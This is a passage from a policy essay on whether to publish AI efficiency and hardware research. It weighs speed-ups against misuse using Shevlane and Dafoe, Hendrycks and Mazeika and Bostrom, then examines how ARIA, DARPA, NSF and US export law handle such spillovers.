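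Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research. Their main examples are systems that imitate people, so the conclusion applies only partly to kernels and compilers, which are several steps away from any particular attack. They also leave out every benefit of publication except security, and say that their framework should be only one part of a decision about publishing.

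### What one paper changes

If costs fall threefold a year, a method that makes training 1.2 times as cheap is worth this much ordinary progress:

12 × log(1.2) ÷ log(3) = 2.0 months

The method therefore lets a group with a fixed budget afford a given capability two months sooner. This lead would be 5.4 months if costs fell 1.5-fold a year, and 1.2 months if they fell sixfold.

Authors often quote the speed-up of the part they worked on. If a kernel runs 1.2 times as fast but accounts for only a fifth of the training time, the whole run becomes 1.034 times as fast. The capability then arrives 11 days sooner.

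It may not arrive sooner at all if someone else was about to release the same method. Let T be the number of months until the group can afford the capability with the method, and d the number of months until another team would have published it. For the two-month speed-up, when T is less than d, publication brings the capability forward by

min(2, d − T) months

and when T is d or more, it makes no difference. Suppose the other team is three months behind and the group can afford the capability in two months if the method is public. Without the paper, ordinary progress would have brought it within reach in month four, but the other team's release in month three would have done so first. The paper therefore gains the group one month.

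Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and disregard whether others are about to publish similar work. Otherwise every team can justify publishing by saying that others will, and all of them publish.

Six independent speed-ups of 1.2 times multiply to almost exactly three, so six such papers a year would produce the whole threefold fall in costs. If the field withheld three of the six, and nobody used them, costs would fall only 1.73-fold a year. A hundredfold fall would then take 8.4 years instead of 4.2.

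Those four extra years are an upper limit, because companies would go on using their own unpublished methods and much of the fall in costs comes from better training text and manufacturing, which systems researchers don't control. A conference committee or company that sets a rule for many papers should still consider the four-year figure. An author has much less influence if nobody would follow her in not publishing, so the smaller figure describes her choice better.

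She should still consider the line of research her paper belongs to, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. Some people thought GPT-2 would be useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon became easier to steer.

### Capabilities externalities

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, a method that makes a model more truthful may work by making it more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this side effect a capabilities externality. They recommend measuring how each method affects both a safety goal and general ability, and they prefer methods that improve safety without much changing general ability. They don't consider greater ability bad in itself, since it can help a model avoid mistakes as well as do more damage. Their checklist for authors includes efficiency and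 scalability among the general goals that signal an externality.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for safety researchers, and their test is of little use for choosing between two kernels. Almost every systems result makes AI more capable for the same money, and few have a safety goal to offset that, so nearly all of them fail the test. Hendrycks and Mazeika also point out that research on general capabilities is not neglected. That is a good reason for a safety researcher to work on something else, but it also suggests that one more speed-up adds little to overall progress in capabilities.

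The test is more useful for systems work on safety measures. Suppose a company uses a second model to check its main model's answers for signs of misuse, and the check adds 20% to the cost of each answer. A faster kernel makes both models cheaper to run, so the check still adds 20%. But if a researcher lets the second model reuse results that the main model has already computed, and the added cost falls to 2%, the check becomes cheaper while the main model costs the same to run. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect designers to include more safety features when those features cost less.

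### Choosing which technology comes first

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of thinking to whole technologies. It proposes delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up ones that reduce it, so that protection arrives before the danger. The protective technology can make the dangerous one safer, defend people against it, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) makes essentially the same proposal under a new name.

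Differential technology development requires someone to predict what a technology will do. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes a case where this failed. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used a translation in the US stealth bomber project. Sandberg helped to develop the proposal, but he concedes that it is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are mixed and unpredictable. Compilers and matrix units are highly general technologies, so conference reviewers are unlikely to predict their effects better than the censors predicted the military use of Ufimtsev's work.

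Withholding results also requires nearly everyone to cooperate. Suppose 20 groups independently discover a method that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same dynamic helps protective research, since a good project can go ahead even if only one funder sees its value. Differential technology development therefore helps systems researchers more in choosing a project than in deciding whether to publish a finished one. It is a good reason to work on secure hardware or cheaper monitoring before anyone urgently needs them.

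### How openness affects the leader's lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was more concerned about competition between developers than about attackers. He expected greater openness to speed up AI only modestly, and thought that in the near term this would probably do more good than harm. His main worry was that openness would bring competitors closer together in the final stages of a race to build extremely advanced AI. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to test a safety measure, or use one that makes its system slower, but it might lose its lead by doing either if a rival is close behind.

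Bostrom describes a safety measure that needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and already uses the 1.2-times speed-up in private. Publication then helps only its rival and shortens the lead by up to two months, which leaves just enough time for the work. A second such paper would leave too little time. If neither company had the method, publication would speed up both and leave the lead about the same.

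This argument assumes that the leader will use its lead for safety, but the leader might use it to gain power instead. In *Clopen AI*, a response to Bostrom and others, Krakovna (2016) considers it reasonable to fear that a few people will control such a system and choose its values. Bostrom accepts that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits for itself. He also considers publishing freely now and stopping later, since today's results will probably have spread by the final stages anyway. But a company that can stop publishing at any time gives its rivals little reason to believe that it will share the benefits.

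### Three results compared

An attention kernel that speeds up training by 1.2 times is the easiest of these cases, and the researcher should publish it. The richest developers may already have something similar, so developers without kernel engineers gain the most. A few of them may be malicious, but malicious groups seldom train large models.

A method for training over home internet connections may not save any money. *Agora* describes a volunteer run that was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. If the volunteers' computing had cost the same as the cluster's, each useful operation would have been 1.6 times as expensive, which is equivalent to losing five months of progress. The timing formula doesn't account for the attraction of the method, which is that people can use chips they already own, or the worry that they can train a model without a data centre that a government could find.

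Before publishing a method for training models on volunteers' computers, an author needs to know how large a model volunteers can train and whether the method will still work at a hundred times the size. Current volunteer runs are so far behind frontier runs that publication seems reasonable. Considering the whole line of research matters most here, because papers that each look harmless may together add up to something harmful. An author who finds a way to close most of the gap should consult people outside her team before releasing it.

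The third case is a hardware security feature, such as a circuit that encrypts a model's parameters in memory so that only an approved program can read them. Its designer needs outside experts to look for faults, and other chip makers can adopt the feature only if they know how it works. Publication mostly helps defenders here, although a criminal could use the same encryption to hide a model from the company that rents out the chip.

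The defence would spread slowly, because users would have to buy new chips, and some would find ways round it. Sandberg describes the locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Many in the military resented them, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. If researchers later found a fault in the encryption circuit, it would make sense to delay publication so that the manufacturer could work on a fix, though this might take much longer than a software update.

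### The case for publishing

Outsiders can easily check a claimed speed-up if they have the code, as users did with Sakana AI's kernels. When code isn't public, comparisons become less reliable, as with vLLM and Orca. MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems, has evaluators check accepted papers under its *Call for Artifact Evaluations*. They test whether the software and data behind a paper are available, work, and reproduce the main results.

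Universities tend to gain more from public code than large companies do, as the results for FlashAttention suggest. Some of the academics who benefit study how models fail, which requires training and running many models.

Efficient software can also save electricity. If each chip in the 694,000-chip-hour training run from the first section draws one kilowatt, including cooling, making the run 1.2 times as fast saves about 116,000 kilowatt-hours. A busier chip draws more power, so the real saving would be somewhat smaller. The saving disappears if the developer uses the spare time to train a larger model, as leading developers usually have.

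Openness can help outsiders judge whether a company's AI is safe. Bostrom thinks developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about ability, because they get less objective feedback on safety, so safety work may gain more from outside critics. Shevlane and Dafoe also think openness lets people see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. But outsiders can learn very little from a kernel about how a model will behave, so these arguments support publishing test results, safety methods and plans much more strongly than publishing systems code. Bostrom treats these as separate decisions.

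The argument about power is stronger, because a company can keep its methods secret without slowing its own work. If universities stopped publishing systems research, small developers would lose their main free source of these methods, while the largest companies would be least affected because they employ their own kernel engineers. Their lead might grow. Bostrom would welcome that if they used the lead to be careful, but anyone who distrusts those companies would object to it.

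Shevlane and Dafoe also mention economic growth, international cooperation and greater civilian control of science. For an ordinary speed-up, the benefits to honest users are fairly certain and begin at once, while the harm is that a small number of people can afford something dangerous weeks sooner. The balance would be different for a method that cut the cost of training by a factor of ten, which by the same formula would bring capabilities forward by up to 25 months.

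### Delay, partial release and limited access

Computer scientists were already discussing compromises in 2018, according to Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University wanted authors to publish potentially harmful work together with ideas for reducing the harm. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought researchers should withhold results in rare cases. Scharre suggested doing so when a harmful finding is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Few kernels meet both conditions. Anyone can run one once the code is public, but they are rarely hard to discover, because several teams are usually trying to speed up the same operation on the same chip.

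Delaying publication by six months gives a software company time to fix a flaw. For a method that gives a 1.2-times speed-up, the same delay can postpone only the capabilities that would have become feasible during those six months, each by no more than two months. Until publication, everyone who would have used the method pays up to 20% more for computing.

Conference reviewing already takes about that long. USENIX's *OSDI '26 Call for Papers* set a submission deadline of 11 December 2025 for a leading conference on systems software, which opened seven months later, on 13 July 2026. Authors who posted their papers online at submission gave up this delay, probably without thinking of it as a safety measure.

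Researchers can also publish an idea but withhold the code. This stops people who could run a kernel but couldn't write one, until someone else writes it for them. It does little to stop a well-funded company or a government, and honest users have to repeat the work. Reports of failures can also be useful. For example, NVIDIA's report that its attempt to train entirely in 4-bit numbers failed can save other developers a wasted run. *When Failures Travel*, a preliminary analysis, argues that military researchers can benefit from such reports. That is plausible, but if researchers stopped reporting failures, they would waste a lot of computing repeating one another's mistakes.

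A researcher can release code in stages, giving it to a few people first and watching what happens. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) describes openness as a continuum that includes controlled access, which limits the work to trusted people who agree to certain terms. Controlled access works less well for code than for a model on a company's own servers, because anyone who has a copy of the code can pass it on. Somebody also has to decide whom to trust, and researchers at little-known institutions may find it hardest to get approval.

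Conference rules can prohibit some of these arrangements. USENIX will not consider OSDI '27 submissions that come with a nondisclosure agreement. At MLSys, by contrast, evaluators keep the code they test confidential, so an author could in principle have them confirm her results before she releases the code publicly.

### What conferences ask

Machine learning venues have an established process for questions about harm. NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's largest conferences, recruited ethics reviewers to read up to five papers each. TMLR, a machine learning journal, expects authors to discuss the ethical and societal consequences of their work without "excessive speculation".

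Systems venues emphasize other things when describing the papers they want. MLSys said its 2026 committee would choose papers for novelty, quality, interest and impact, and it listed efficient training, inference and serving as its first topic. Impact here presumably means influence on the field. OSDI covers the "implications" of systems software as well as its design, so a paper about harmful effects could fit its scope.

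Two workshops have gone further. MLArchSys, a workshop on machine learning and chip design, adopted guidelines from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR for its 2025 papers. Its checklist includes research ethics and societal impact. HotEthics invited papers for 2026 on the ethics of computer systems from chips to data centres, including their environmental impact.

A checklist of this kind would still catch few systems papers. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, a paper on a better image generator can be expected to mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic method for optimising neural networks doesn't have to mention that it would let people train deepfake models faster. This is sensible for a single paper, because every author would otherwise write the same paragraph. But nobody then has to estimate the combined effect of hundreds of such papers, which, unlike the effect of a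 single paper, is large enough to matter.

### What companies hold back

A company can choose not to submit a systems result to any conference, often for mixed reasons. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic gave a safety reason for generally not publishing research that advances general capabilities, including work that makes language models more efficient. It didn't want to speed up capabilities progress. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left the hardware, training compute and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4.

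Google DeepMind seems to have restricted publication mainly for commercial reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Six months is long enough to protect a product from competitors but, by the timing calculation above, too short to affect a capability that is several years away.

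Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping an efficient kernel secret for safety or for commercial advantage, because secrecy protects its lead either way. A company would be giving better evidence of a safety motive if it withheld something it could profit from releasing, or shared a safety method that its competitors could use.

Companies also have commercial reasons to publish. Bostrom notes that a firm can profit from giving an idea away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. NVIDIA's 4-bit training recipe fits this pattern, since developers need suitable chips to use it. DeepSeek's decision to release tools for its supplier's chips may fit it too. Bostrom also observes that researchers, particularly talented young ones who still have a reputation to make, prefer employers who let them publish. A company that withholds too much may lose these researchers.

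Google DeepMind still published *Decoupled DiLoCo* in 2026, after the reported tightening. Methods for training across scattered sites worry people concerned with oversight more than faster kernels do, so a company that restricted publication mainly for safety would have good reason to hold that paper back. Google DeepMind may have delayed it for some months, but outsiders can't tell.

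## How do funders weigh cheaper AI against its misuse?

Funders of AI hardware research usually ask applicants about ethics, legal restrictions and foreign ties. They seldom ask how people might misuse the cheaper AI their research would produce, and several funders count wider access to AI as a benefit. Funders have good reasons not to examine every small speed-up, but those reasons are weaker when a programme aims to cut costs a thousandfold.

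### ARIA's thousandfold target

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research with large potential benefits, opened its Scaling Compute programme to applicants in March 2024. The programme aimed to show that the hardware cost of training large AI models could fall more than a thousandfold without depending mainly on the most advanced chip factories, according to its call for proposals, *Scaling compute* (2024).

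Suraj Bramhavar, the electrical engineer who directs the programme, argued in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (2023) that the traditional ways of improving chips had stopped yielding gains while demand for AI computing kept growing. He thought large savings were physically possible because natural systems process information far more efficiently than computers do. He focused on training because most AI hardware researchers were already working on inference, and he believed much of AI's benefit to society depends on developers being able to train new models. He also expected the results to reach weather prediction and communications later, which would be a spillover from AI to other fields.

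ARIA offered up to £39 million for the research and planned another £3 million for an outside team to check the targets. According to its *Scaling Compute* (2026), ARIA initially funded 12 projects. Some teams are designing new computing circuits, including some that use the noise digital designers try to suppress. Others work on the links between chips, or write software that predicts the speed, power use and cost of a complete system before anyone builds it. The technical targets are demanding. For example, a team working on matrix inversion had to aim for a tenth of the time and a thousandth of the energy of the best alternative.

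ARIA illustrated its cost target with a standard training test that 512 H100s finished in 58 minutes, at a total cost of £4.4 million. Most of that must be the price of the machine, since renting 512 chips for 58 minutes at $2 an hour each would cost about $1,000. A thousandfold cut would therefore mean a machine that costs about £4,400 and does the same job.

With costs already falling threefold a year, the earlier timing formula implies that a thousandfold cut would bring a capability within reach 6.3 years sooner. The real effect would be smaller, because new hardware takes years to reach the market and ordinary chips improve in the meantime. If they improve by 49% a year, they would do 54 times as much per dollar after ten years. Hardware that took those ten years to meet ARIA's original target would then be about 19 times as cost-effective as ordinary chips, which would bring the capability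 forward by 2.7 years. However, ARIA keeps updating its assessment of commercial hardware, so the target for its teams changes too.

### From training models to running them

The programme has since shifted towards running models. In February 2026, ARIA announced £50 million for the Scaling Inference Lab, roughly doubling its investment. The Lab plans to build a new rack of AI hardware every six months, each containing one unproven technology, so people can run real models on it and compare it with commercial systems. The government has added £20 million, according to the Lab's page on ARIA's *Scaling Compute* site. CommonAI, a non-profit company, runs the Lab and selects its partners.

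The first racks differ in who could use the results. One tests whether splitting a model's layers between chips can get useful performance from cheap and older GPUs. Another combines different kinds of accelerator, a third uses optical switches, and a fourth uses optical processors from the British company Lumai. If the Lab publishes software for old GPUs, anyone who owns some can use it immediately, whereas a buyer has to get an optical processor from its maker, who can ask what it is for.

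Cheaper inference also helps attackers more than cheaper training does. The attack on 10,000 targets in the earlier example takes a billion tokens. A $10,000 server would need 19 months to produce them, but only 14 hours if hardware did a thousand times as much per dollar.

ARIA's current programme page, *Scaling Compute*, lists better access to a critical technology among the expected benefits, along with economic growth and less dependence on leading-edge chip manufacturing. It is fair to call this access a benefit because most of the people who gained it would be honest, but dishonest people could also get the same machine.

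To avoid the need for advanced factories, ARIA asked its main hardware teams for designs that existing factories could make with the standard process for digital chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which leaves Britain dependent on them but also lets governments control supply at a small number of places. If ARIA's designs matched the best accelerators, Britain would have more suppliers to choose from, but so would countries that can't buy the best accelerators today.

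### What ARIA asks about risk

Bramhavar's 2023 thesis ended with open questions about which computing tasks to focus on, how high to set the targets, what to compare results with, what the hardware would cost at industrial scale, what else affects whether a technology reaches the market, and how much to award. *Moving Targets in AI* (Bramhavar, 2025) described a meeting at which he asked the 12 teams whether to replace the cost target, which models to focus on and how ARIA could help. Neither set of questions included misuse.

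ARIA may still consider misuse, because it handles social risks under a separate policy. Under its *Ethics and Social Responsibility Policy* (2024), each programme director has to form a view of the programme's intended benefits and potential social or ethical risks. ARIA's leaders and outside evaluators consider this view before they approve the programme, and a committee of the board can make recommendations. The policy is dated April 2024, a month after the call for proposals, though it may describe what staff were already doing.

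The policy also limits this responsibility. It states that "ARIA's job is not to determine what is best for society", and leaves governance and deployment to the companies and public bodies that develop the technology further. This division of labour is sensible when those later developers can still change course, but it works less well for open-source software, which nobody can recall once it is released.

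ARIA's *Programme Call* (2024) requires applicants to describe any regulatory, legal and ethical risks they perceive and how they would manage them. They must also list import, export or security restrictions that might affect the project. Reviewers for Scaling Compute then check whether a proposal identifies the major ethical, legal or regulatory risks and has a workable plan for them. The requirement to describe risks is general, so an applicant could discuss misuse, but a team designing a memory device could also reasonably write about patents and laboratory safety.

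Under ARIA's *Project review and selection process* (2024), staff first check each applicant's identity, possible national security risks and conflicts of interest. The programme director then assesses full proposals with at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA. They give scores and advice, but none can reject a proposal. The director recommends a set of projects, and ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision.

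ARIA asks applicants to some of its other programmes about a specific danger. *Exploring Climate Cooling Full Proposal Guidelines* (2024) requires anyone planning an outdoor experiment to explain how they will follow the programme's principles for such experiments. *Forecasting Tipping Points Full Proposal* (2024) tells applicants to assess the environmental impact of producing and deploying their full sensing system, so they have to consider the technology at scale instead of the prototype. ARIA could similarly ask hardware designers about the effects of selling their machine widely.

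There is little evidence of how ARIA's internal review works in practice. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the ethics committee met twice in a year when the agency's portfolio grew to 15 programmes. Specialist advisers also assisted directors and helped choose some projects. The agency's six top risks were about its culture, programme selection, passive management, cyber attacks, data incidents and key staff. None concerned harmful uses of the technology it funds. ARIA promised to assess the ethical and governance implications of a programme on helping wild species adapt, but its entry on Scaling Compute included no such promise. ARIA may have examined misuse more thoroughly in private. The agency is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, as its *Reporting and policies* page notes, so outsiders can't use that law to find out.

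Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA's board, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both positions. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what safeguards were in place. ARIA's chief executive has the final say on projects, but the board decides how much risk ARIA will accept, and Anthropic would benefit from cheaper computing.

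### Funding safety at the same time

ARIA's first two programmes were Scaling Compute and Safeguarded AI. According to an ARIA funding notice, Safeguarded AI aims to give AI systems numerical safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The original plan was to combine a mathematical model of a setting, such as an electricity grid, with precise rules about what must not happen there. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid, and a separate program would accept it only with a proof that the chance of breaking those rules was low enough.

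The agency also offered £3.4 million to economists, lawyers and other social scientists to study how society could make good use of such systems. It has since changed parts of the programme to focus on technical foundations and tools.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme could make AI safer where operators choose to use its tools. It does little about deliberate misuse, since a criminal with a cheap server has no reason to ask for a safety proof. Even the operators benefit only if the tools arrive in time. If cheap hardware came on the market in 2032 and usable guarantees in 2035, operators would have the hardware for three years without the guarantees, and doubling the speed of both programmes wouldn't eliminate that gap. Nothing in ARIA's main Scaling Compute documents makes progress on hardware depend on progress in Safeguarded AI.

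Applicants to the safety programme didn't have to say much about misuse either. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) asked them for a short description of any import, export, security, ethical, legal or regulatory restrictions they knew of.

### The UK AI Hardware Plan

The British government took a similar approach on a larger scale in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June. It promised over £1.1 billion of public and private investment. The main items are a £750 million supercomputer made of several kinds of chips, up to £150 million for a venture fund, £120 million for innovation and £80 million for skills. The government will spend £400 million of the supercomputer budget on specialised chips, so that young companies have an early customer.

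The plan mentions security often, but mostly in terms of protecting AI systems and Britain's chip supply. An £18 million research programme will cover hardware security, including memory safety. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, which attackers can exploit to steal data or take control. The government backs CHERI, a British design in which the processor checks that each memory access stays within its permitted range. It also wants Britain to depend less on a few foreign suppliers.

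Under the plan, officials will also help chip designers obtain export licences that suit their business while meeting the country's security obligations, and they will advise start-ups that need a licence. Licensing concerns who may receive a particular product. The government doesn't discuss in the plan whether cheaper AI hardware in general could make dangerous capabilities more widely available.

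The CHERI work may still help with that problem. Attackers who can run AI cheaply can look for more software flaws, and a processor that blocks a whole class of flaws would protect its owner whichever model the attacker used. But the £18 million security programme is less than 2% of the total, and its protection would spread slowly, like that of other hardware defences.

### American and philanthropic funders

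DARPA, the US military's research agency, gives its programme managers a lot of freedom, and ARIA borrowed much of this model. Managers must answer questions drawn up by a former director, George Heilmeier, including who would care about the result, what difference it would make and what the risks are. In practice, the question about risks is mostly about why the project might fail. DARPA typically judges applicants on technical merit, contribution to its mission and cost. The manager recommends proposals, and more senior officials approve them.

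DARPA also examines the foreign ties of senior researchers on unclassified projects. This check can stop a foreign government from getting early access through a member of the team. But most spillovers happen when people read the paper or buy the chip later, and the check doesn't affect them. For example, the researchers behind Brook, which DARPA helped to fund, could all have passed, and others could still have used their work.

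The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, judges proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts. Applicants describe broader impacts as benefits to society, such as better education or stronger industry. Outside experts review the proposals, an NSF programme officer recommends which to fund, and a senior official approves the choice.

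In 2024, NSF announced an additional research-security review, starting with quantum technology. Its staff check researchers' foreign appointments and funding, whether these were properly disclosed, and whether the work has foreseeable national security uses. The last check is the closest to an assessment of spillovers, but the review is mainly meant to protect American research from foreign governments. It doesn't cover a domestic criminal who benefits from a faster compiler. The European Union's main research programme has a similar gap, because it defines dual use narrowly as usable for both civilian and military purposes.

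In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress directed NSF to have applicants address ethical and societal considerations, including ways their research could enable significant harm, intended or not. NSF asked the public in 2023 how it should do this. The requirement would be broad enough to cover research that makes AI cheaper, but hardware researchers would need guidance to give more than a standard answer.

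The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has taken a clearer position on capability research. In 2023, it joined NSF in funding research on safe AI systems. The programme excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at its ordinary tasks. This rule is close to the test Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed for capabilities externalities. Applicants had to show a separate safety benefit, and NSF's reviewers and staff judged whether they had.

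The rule applied only to people seeking money for safety research, so it didn't affect a chip designer applying elsewhere. Open Philanthropy has also paid for capabilities. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gained a board seat, hoping to influence how OpenAI handled safety. A funder can take the risks of AI seriously and still decide that a capable developer is worth supporting.

### Why funders leave the spillover out

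If a new memory device ever reaches a criminal, it will be through a chip maker, a server company and someone who publishes a model. Someone reviewing a proposal for the device can't say much about those steps. If funders asked applicants to discuss misuse, most would write the same paragraph, as with conference checklists, which wouldn't help reviewers choose between proposals.

Funders can also point out that others would pay for the work. Fractile, a British company that designs chips for running AI models, raised £165 million in May 2026, more than ARIA has committed to all of Scaling Compute. If ARIA had turned down a similar project for fear of misuse, private investors might have funded it a few months later.

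But ARIA can't use this argument freely, because it says its programmes should unlock things that are unlikely to happen without it, and Bramhavar looked for areas that industry neglected. If ARIA's money makes cheap hardware arrive five years sooner, the benefits and the misuse both come five years sooner. ARIA is responsible for neither if someone else would have built the hardware at the same time. A funder that claims credit for the benefits should also count the misuse.

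Benefits are also easier to count. The government can report that it raised the number of students with semiconductor bursaries from 300 to 500, or that a company opened a factory, but nobody can count the frauds that expensive computing prevented. National funders also have an incentive to focus on the benefits, because jobs and tax revenue arise at home while the victims of misuse may live anywhere.

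Even a complete assessment would probably favour funding most of this research. Universities, hospitals and small companies would use cheaper computing too, and a laboratory prototype harms nobody. Funders can reasonably leave decisions about sales to licensing officials and decisions about models to the people who release them. But a programme may fix the important features of a design, including where factories can make it and which parts are open source, long before those officials see it.

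### What an assessment could ask

A funder could weigh misuse only for programmes that aim to cut the cost of AI at least tenfold. A gain of that size justifies a few pages of analysis, but not every 1.2-fold speed-up does. The funder should also do most of the analysis itself, once per programme, because applicants see only their own component and have an interest in calling it harmless.

A funder first has to estimate what someone with $10,000 or $1 million could do if the programme succeeded that they couldn't do by downloading a model and renting chips. For Scaling Compute, that would probably involve running models privately in large volumes. The funder then has to estimate the chance of success. If a thousandfold cut in cost has a 1% chance of happening and would bring capabilities forward by 6.3 years, the expected effect is 23 days. At a 10% chance, it is about seven and a half months.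 These averages are only a rough guide, since the programme will either succeed or not, and a funder can wait for better evidence before doing anything costly.

An assessment should also cover who could make, buy or copy the result. Software for GPUs that people already own deserves more attention than a processor that only one company can supply. ARIA requires the Scaling Compute simulator to be open source. This seems harmless because the simulator predicts hardware performance and doesn't make existing chips faster. If a project produced a design that older factories in many countries could manufacture, the funder would need to weigh the gain in supply against the loss of control over that supply.

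Finally, the funder could decide in advance what result would trigger a review. ARIA already sets quarterly milestones and points at which it can stop a project, so this would add little paperwork. It might, for instance, reconsider its publication plans once a complete rack ran a large model at a tenth of the cost of the best commercial system. AISI, which signed a collaboration agreement with ARIA in 2025, could advise on what people might use such a rack for. Someone other than the programme director should lead the review, because the director chose the goal and will want the project to reach it.

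## What do governments control, and why is most published research exempt?

US law requires a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, but it lets anyone publish a paper or a program that helps those chips do more work. This exemption goes back to a 1985 presidential directive. Courts have since made it harder to remove by ruling that source code is a form of speech. Since 2023, some members of Congress have wanted to narrow the exemption, mainly because Chinese companies use RISC-V, an open chip standard that began at an American university.

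### What US export law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers physical items, software and "technology", which here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A finished accelerator is a physical item, the program engineers use to lay out its circuits is software, and the unpublished circuit plans are technology.

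An exporter must first check whether the EAR apply. If they do, she looks for her product on a control list, which describes items by technical features such as arithmetic speed, and then considers the country, the recipient and the intended use. Even a product that isn't on the control list can need a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations, including Huawei, that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Published research is outside the EAR, so the later checks don't apply and Huawei's engineers are free to read it.

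US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), written for research universities, lists conversation and the inspection of equipment among the ways to release technology. A professor who explains a controlled design to a visiting Chinese student may therefore need the same licence she would need to email the plans to China.

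### The two research exclusions

The first exclusion covers published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software and technology count as published once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further. Releasing them through a library, an open conference or a public website is enough. A researcher may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers if she intends to make it public once it is accepted. This applies even if no journal accepts the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

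The second is the fundamental research exclusion, which protects work before publication. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion has little to do with how basic the work is, so a faster matrix unit qualifies as easily as a theorem if its designers are free to publish it.

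A sponsor can briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights, or check that it doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, without the research losing the exclusion. If a company sponsor can forbid publication for other reasons, the exclusion doesn't apply until that restriction ends. The exclusion covers only what the research produces. If a chip manufacturer lends a university confidential details of its process, those details remain under the EAR even though the university uses them for fundamental research. LBNL, a US national laboratory in Berkeley, warns its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they agree to limit a research team by citizenship.

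### The 1985 directive

LBNL takes its definition of fundamental research from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. Officials had feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American university research. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the technology lost to the Soviets, and that the country would be safer staying ahead through open science.

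UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies, quotes the directive's main rule. If national security requires the government to control information from federally funded fundamental research, it must classify that information. Otherwise, officials may not restrict the research or its publication unless a statute allows it. An official who wants secrecy therefore has to identify particular work as sensitive, so researchers don't have to guess which results the government might object to later.

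The directive applies to federally funded work at universities, colleges and laboratories, but the exclusions in the EAR are wider and also cover companies that publish. Neither is very secure on its own, because a president could withdraw the directive and BIS can change its regulations quickly. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), for instance, cites a law that lets the agency issue a final rule without first asking for public comment. The constitutional protection of speech is much harder to change.

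### Source code as speech

In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government classed encryption software as a munition at the time and told him he needed a licence. He sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled two to one that requiring a licence to publish source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The majority reasoned that programmers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, and the ruling never became binding precedent.

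Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court also recognised that code makes a computer do something. The government may regulate that function if it has an important enough reason, such as national security, and can show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges sent the case back to a lower court to consider the relaxed rules.

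On this reasoning, the government would find it very hard to ban a paper that explains how FlashAttention works. It would have a better chance of restricting the kernel itself, which anyone can run. But it would still need to show a real harm, and that would be difficult because a kernel that speeds up every language model isn't tied to any particular harmful use.

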